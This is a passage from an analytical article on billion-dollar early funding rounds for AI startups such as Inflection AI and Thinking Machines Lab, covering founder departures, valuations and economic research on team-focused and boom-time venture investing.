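An investor who backs a well-known team can therefore recover some money after the product fails, because a larger company may pay for the team. Microsoft's $653 million comes to about $9 million for each of roughly 70 employees. Fast Company's source put the full cost at more than $1 billion including the employees' pay, which shareholders had no claim on.

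The protection weakens as rounds get larger and teams smaller. Mirendil has raised $1.2 billion and has about 20 people, so a buyer would have to pay about $60 million per person to return the whole sum, or less if the company still had cash. A competitor can also hire a few people at a time without paying the company anything.

Inflection survived and, under its new chief executive, Sean White, turned to business customers. Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) reported in August that the company was limiting free use of Pi, partly to reduce its need for chips. A year after the Microsoft deal, Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) reported that it was focusing on practical tools for businesses and talking less about superintelligence.

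By July 2026, Inflection AI was trying to attract consumers again. Inflection AI (2026) announced Pi Journeys, which helps people through changes such as becoming a parent or caring for a relative, and an updated Pi with better memory and tools for reminders and shopping. The products run on a set of fine-tuned models, a smaller project than the giant models of 2023. The announcement did not include revenue or user numbers. Investors who kept their shares own part of a working company, but it has far less upside than the business they valued at $4 billion.

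### Thinking Machines Lab: $2 billion before a product

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in February 2025. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* lists five other researchers from OpenAI as co-founders and says the first team had 30 people. In April, when it was still unclear what the company would do, Fortune (2025) reported on a possible $2 billion seed round. By June, the company planned to build custom AI to help businesses make money, according to TBPN Digest's *Thinking Machines reveals strategy* (2025).

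Andreessen Horowitz led the round, which valued Thinking Machines at $10 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). The $2 billion investment brought the valuation to $12 billion, so the investors bought 16.7% of the company. They got little control, because Murati can outvote the rest of the board on major decisions, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026). Unhappy investors therefore couldn't use the board to force a sale like Inflection's.

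The first important product was Tinker, which opened to everyone in December 2025. Customers use it to train openly available models on their own data while Thinking Machines runs the hardware, much as River AI does. In July 2026 the company released its own large model, Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as trained from scratch, with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time. Anyone can download Inkling, so the company makes money by charging customers to adapt or run models.

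A newer model, Inkling 2 Small, followed on 6 November. 孙 (2026), in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*, reports that it scored 31 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 13 for its predecessor, Inkling-Small. That would make it the best openly downloadable model from outside China, though the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. In the company's own demonstration, Inkling 2 Small adapted a small Chinese model, Qwen3.5-4B, in four hours for $426 and reduced its prediction errors on new data by about 15%.

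Thinking Machines has delivered roughly what it described in 2025 and has paying customers. Estimates of its annualized revenue range from just over $100 million to several hundred million dollars. Inflection also had a competent model but did not have a comparable business around it.

### Four of six co-founders gone

| Co-founder | Where they went |
|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Still chief executive |
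| John Schulman | Still chief scientist |
| Andrew Tulloch | To Meta in late 2025 |
| Barret Zoph | To OpenAI in January 2026, later to Google |
| Luke Metz | To OpenAI in January 2026, then to Meta in August |
| Lilian Weng | Stepped down in July 2026, then joined OpenAI |

Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, described the January departures as part of a fierce struggle for AI talent. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reported that the company lost five people in a week and that it had fired one of them, Zoph. Weng, by contrast, first stepped back because of her health. Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, put the total loss at a third of the team, though the article's summary doesn't explain how that figure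 was reached.

These departures hurt investors because OpenAI and Meta hired a few people at a time, which normally brings a startup's investors nothing. In the Inflection deal, Microsoft hired nearly all of the staff at once and had a reason to satisfy the shareholders left behind. The Next Web names the departures as one reason Thinking Machines failed to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion or more in late 2025.

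The company recovered better than the departures suggest. It hired Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, to run technical work, and released both Inkling models after most of the departures. This is some evidence that a well-funded lab can survive losing much of its founding team, at least while the chief executive and chief scientist stay.

### What the seed investors now hold

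In November, Business Insider reported that Thinking Machines was negotiating a $5 billion round led by Accel at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, according to 孙. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* calls a $40 billion valuation a fourfold increase from the 2025 pre-money valuation of $10 billion. The seed investors' gain would be smaller, at 3.3 times, because the company was valued at $12 billion after their investment.

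On that basis, their 16.7% would be worth $6.7 billion. The true figure is probably lower, since Nvidia invested an undisclosed amount in March 2026 and the company may have created new shares for employees. They would have to sell their shares to turn any of that value into cash.

Accel and Nvidia both invested in Thinking Machines' seed round. In September, The Next Web reported that Nvidia was expected to supply about half the money in the new round. Thinking Machines plans to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, so the new valuation would be set largely by an existing investor and a supplier with equipment to sell. According to The Next Web, a $40 billion valuation would be 80 to 400 times the company's annualized revenue, depending on which revenue estimate is right.

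Selling the team would not repay investments this large. A payment the size of Microsoft's would cover about a third of the $2 billion seed round, and less than a tenth of the total if the company raised $5 billion more. To repay its investors, Thinking Machines will probably have to become a large, lasting business or find a buyer who expects it to become one.

### Was a billion-dollar Series A unheard of?

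Several companies raised a billion dollars or more at an early stage between 2022 and 2025. Chittum wrote that in Silicon Valley's past a billion-dollar Series A would have seemed "perhaps a typo or an absolute anomaly", which may be true of 2013.

Two of these companies were in biotechnology. Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells, launched in January 2022 with $3 billion. Xaira Therapeutics, which uses AI to discover drugs, launched in April 2024 with more than $1 billion. Both described the money as committed capital and did not call it a Series A. Biotechnology investors often build a company themselves before announcing it, then pay in installments, so the amount announced at launch can cover several years.

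| Company | Year | Amount | How the company or press described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altos Labs | 2022 | $3 billion | Committed capital |
| Inflection AI | 2023 | $1.3 billion | Second round |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | $1 billion | Seed |
| Xaira Therapeutics | 2024 | More than $1 billion | Committed capital |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | $2 billion | Seed |

Safe Superintelligence is an AI lab started by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fortune reported in 2025 that the lab's valuation had reached $30 billion.

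None of these descriptions uses the words "Series A", so Chittum's remark holds if it covers only rounds with that label. But definitions of the term vary. NVCA's older definition, a company's first institutional money, would include the Altos and Xaira launches, and its newer one, typically the second round of it, would include Inflection's $1.3 billion. Billion-dollar early rounds were rare before 2026, but an investor who had followed AI and biotechnology would not have mistaken one for a typo. Companies have since become more willing to call such a round a Series A.

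### Why two companies can't settle it

If one in ten companies that raise a billion dollars early became a great success, the chance that two picked at random would both fall short would be 81% (0.9 × 0.9). If three in ten succeeded, which would be an excellent record for venture capital, the chance would still be 49%. With ten companies, the chance that all would fall short would be 35% in the first case and 3% in the second, which is a clearer difference.

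Inflection and Thinking Machines are not a random sample, either. They are well documented because they raised extraordinary sums and famous people left them. Investors could learn as much from a company that raised $150 million and grew steadily for five years, but fewer journalists would cover it.

The two ideas behind billion-dollar rounds are that a strong founding team is worth paying for and that a boom is a good time to invest. Economists have tested both ideas on thousands of more ordinary startups, though their results don't measure rounds of that size directly.

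### Do investors bet on people, and are they right to?

*Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) describes an experiment on AngelList, a website that connects startups with individual investors. The site sent about 17,000 emails on 21 startups to roughly 4,500 investors. Each email described a startup and could include a strong fact about its founding team, its early sales or user growth, or its existing investors. The researchers randomly chose which of these facts each recipient saw, so recipients of different versions should have been alike in other respects.

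Information about the team made investors about 13% more likely to click through to the startup's page. The other two kinds of information had no clear effect on the average investor, though less experienced investors did respond to them. The random design makes this strong evidence that a good team attracts attention. However, an investor who clicks commits no money, and these startups were looking for far less than a billion dollars.

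*Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2010) follows thousands of founders of venture-backed companies in the United States up to 2000 to test whether those who have succeeded once do so again. It mostly counts a company as a success if it went public or filed to do so. Founders who had already succeeded had about a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with about 20% for first-time founders and those whose last company had failed.

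Part of the advantage came from choosing the right industry at the right time. Of the computer startups founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had timed the market well once tended to do so again, and the paper suggests that customers and suppliers are also more willing to work with a founder they expect to succeed.

If success is worth the same amount in both cases, a rise in the chance of success from 20% to 30% justifies paying 1.5 times as much for the proven founder's company. Mirendil's reported valuation of $5 billion is more than 60 times Carta's median for a Series A, so investors must also expect a far larger payoff if it succeeds. The study doesn't test whether famous founders build larger companies.

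The study also measures reputation by the success of a founder's earlier companies, which leaves out experience at a leading lab. Murati had helped to run one of the world's most valuable startups, but the study would classify her as a first-time founder unless she had previously started a venture-backed company. Suleyman had started one, but it would not count as a success under the study's main definition because Google bought DeepMind before it went public. Working at a leading lab may prepare a founder just as well as starting a company that goes public, but separate evidence would be needed to show this.

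### Startups funded in a boom

Newer research gives one reason to worry about raising too much money early. Lee and Kim (2024), in *When Do Startups Scale?*, used job advertisements to work out when young American companies first recruited managers and salespeople, a sign that they had stopped experimenting and begun to expand. Companies that began recruiting for these jobs within a year of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail. Companies that expand early may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that early expansion caused the failures. Raising a lot of money also doesn't oblige a company to hire salespeople, and Mirendil still has a very small staff, but investors who pay a high price usually expect fast growth.

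*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) covers about 12,000 American startups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2004. It compares those funded when investors were backing many companies with those funded in quieter periods. Startups from active periods were less likely to go public, but the ones that did had higher valuations on their first day of trading and produced more patents, which later inventors cited more often.

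Lower standards alone wouldn't explain why the few companies that survived a boom were unusually valuable. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors back riskier and more original companies when money is plentiful, and they found the same pattern among the most experienced investment firms. To check whether the money itself was responsible, they looked at periods when buyout funds, which acquire mature businesses, had recently raised large sums. Pension funds tend to put more into buyout and venture funds at the same time, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of new startups. The results were consistent with their conclusion.

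A hypothetical example shows how this can be good for the economy and still bad for investors. In a quiet year, 20 of 100 startups go public at $500 million each, for a total of $10 billion. In a boom, only 15 of 100 do, but at $800 million each, for a total of $12 billion. The boom produces 20% more value from the same number of startups, but if investors paid twice as much for their stakes, they earned a much worse return. The study measures what the companies achieved, not what investors made after paying boom prices.

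By the study's measure, the number of startups funded for the first time, 2026 is probably an active year. PitchBook's estimate of that number was on course for a record, though the number of Series A rounds was flat. If the old pattern holds, more of these companies than usual will fail and a few will be worth a great deal. The startups in the study had at least several years to go public before the researchers counted them, so a similar count for the companies of 2026 won't be possible until the 2030s.
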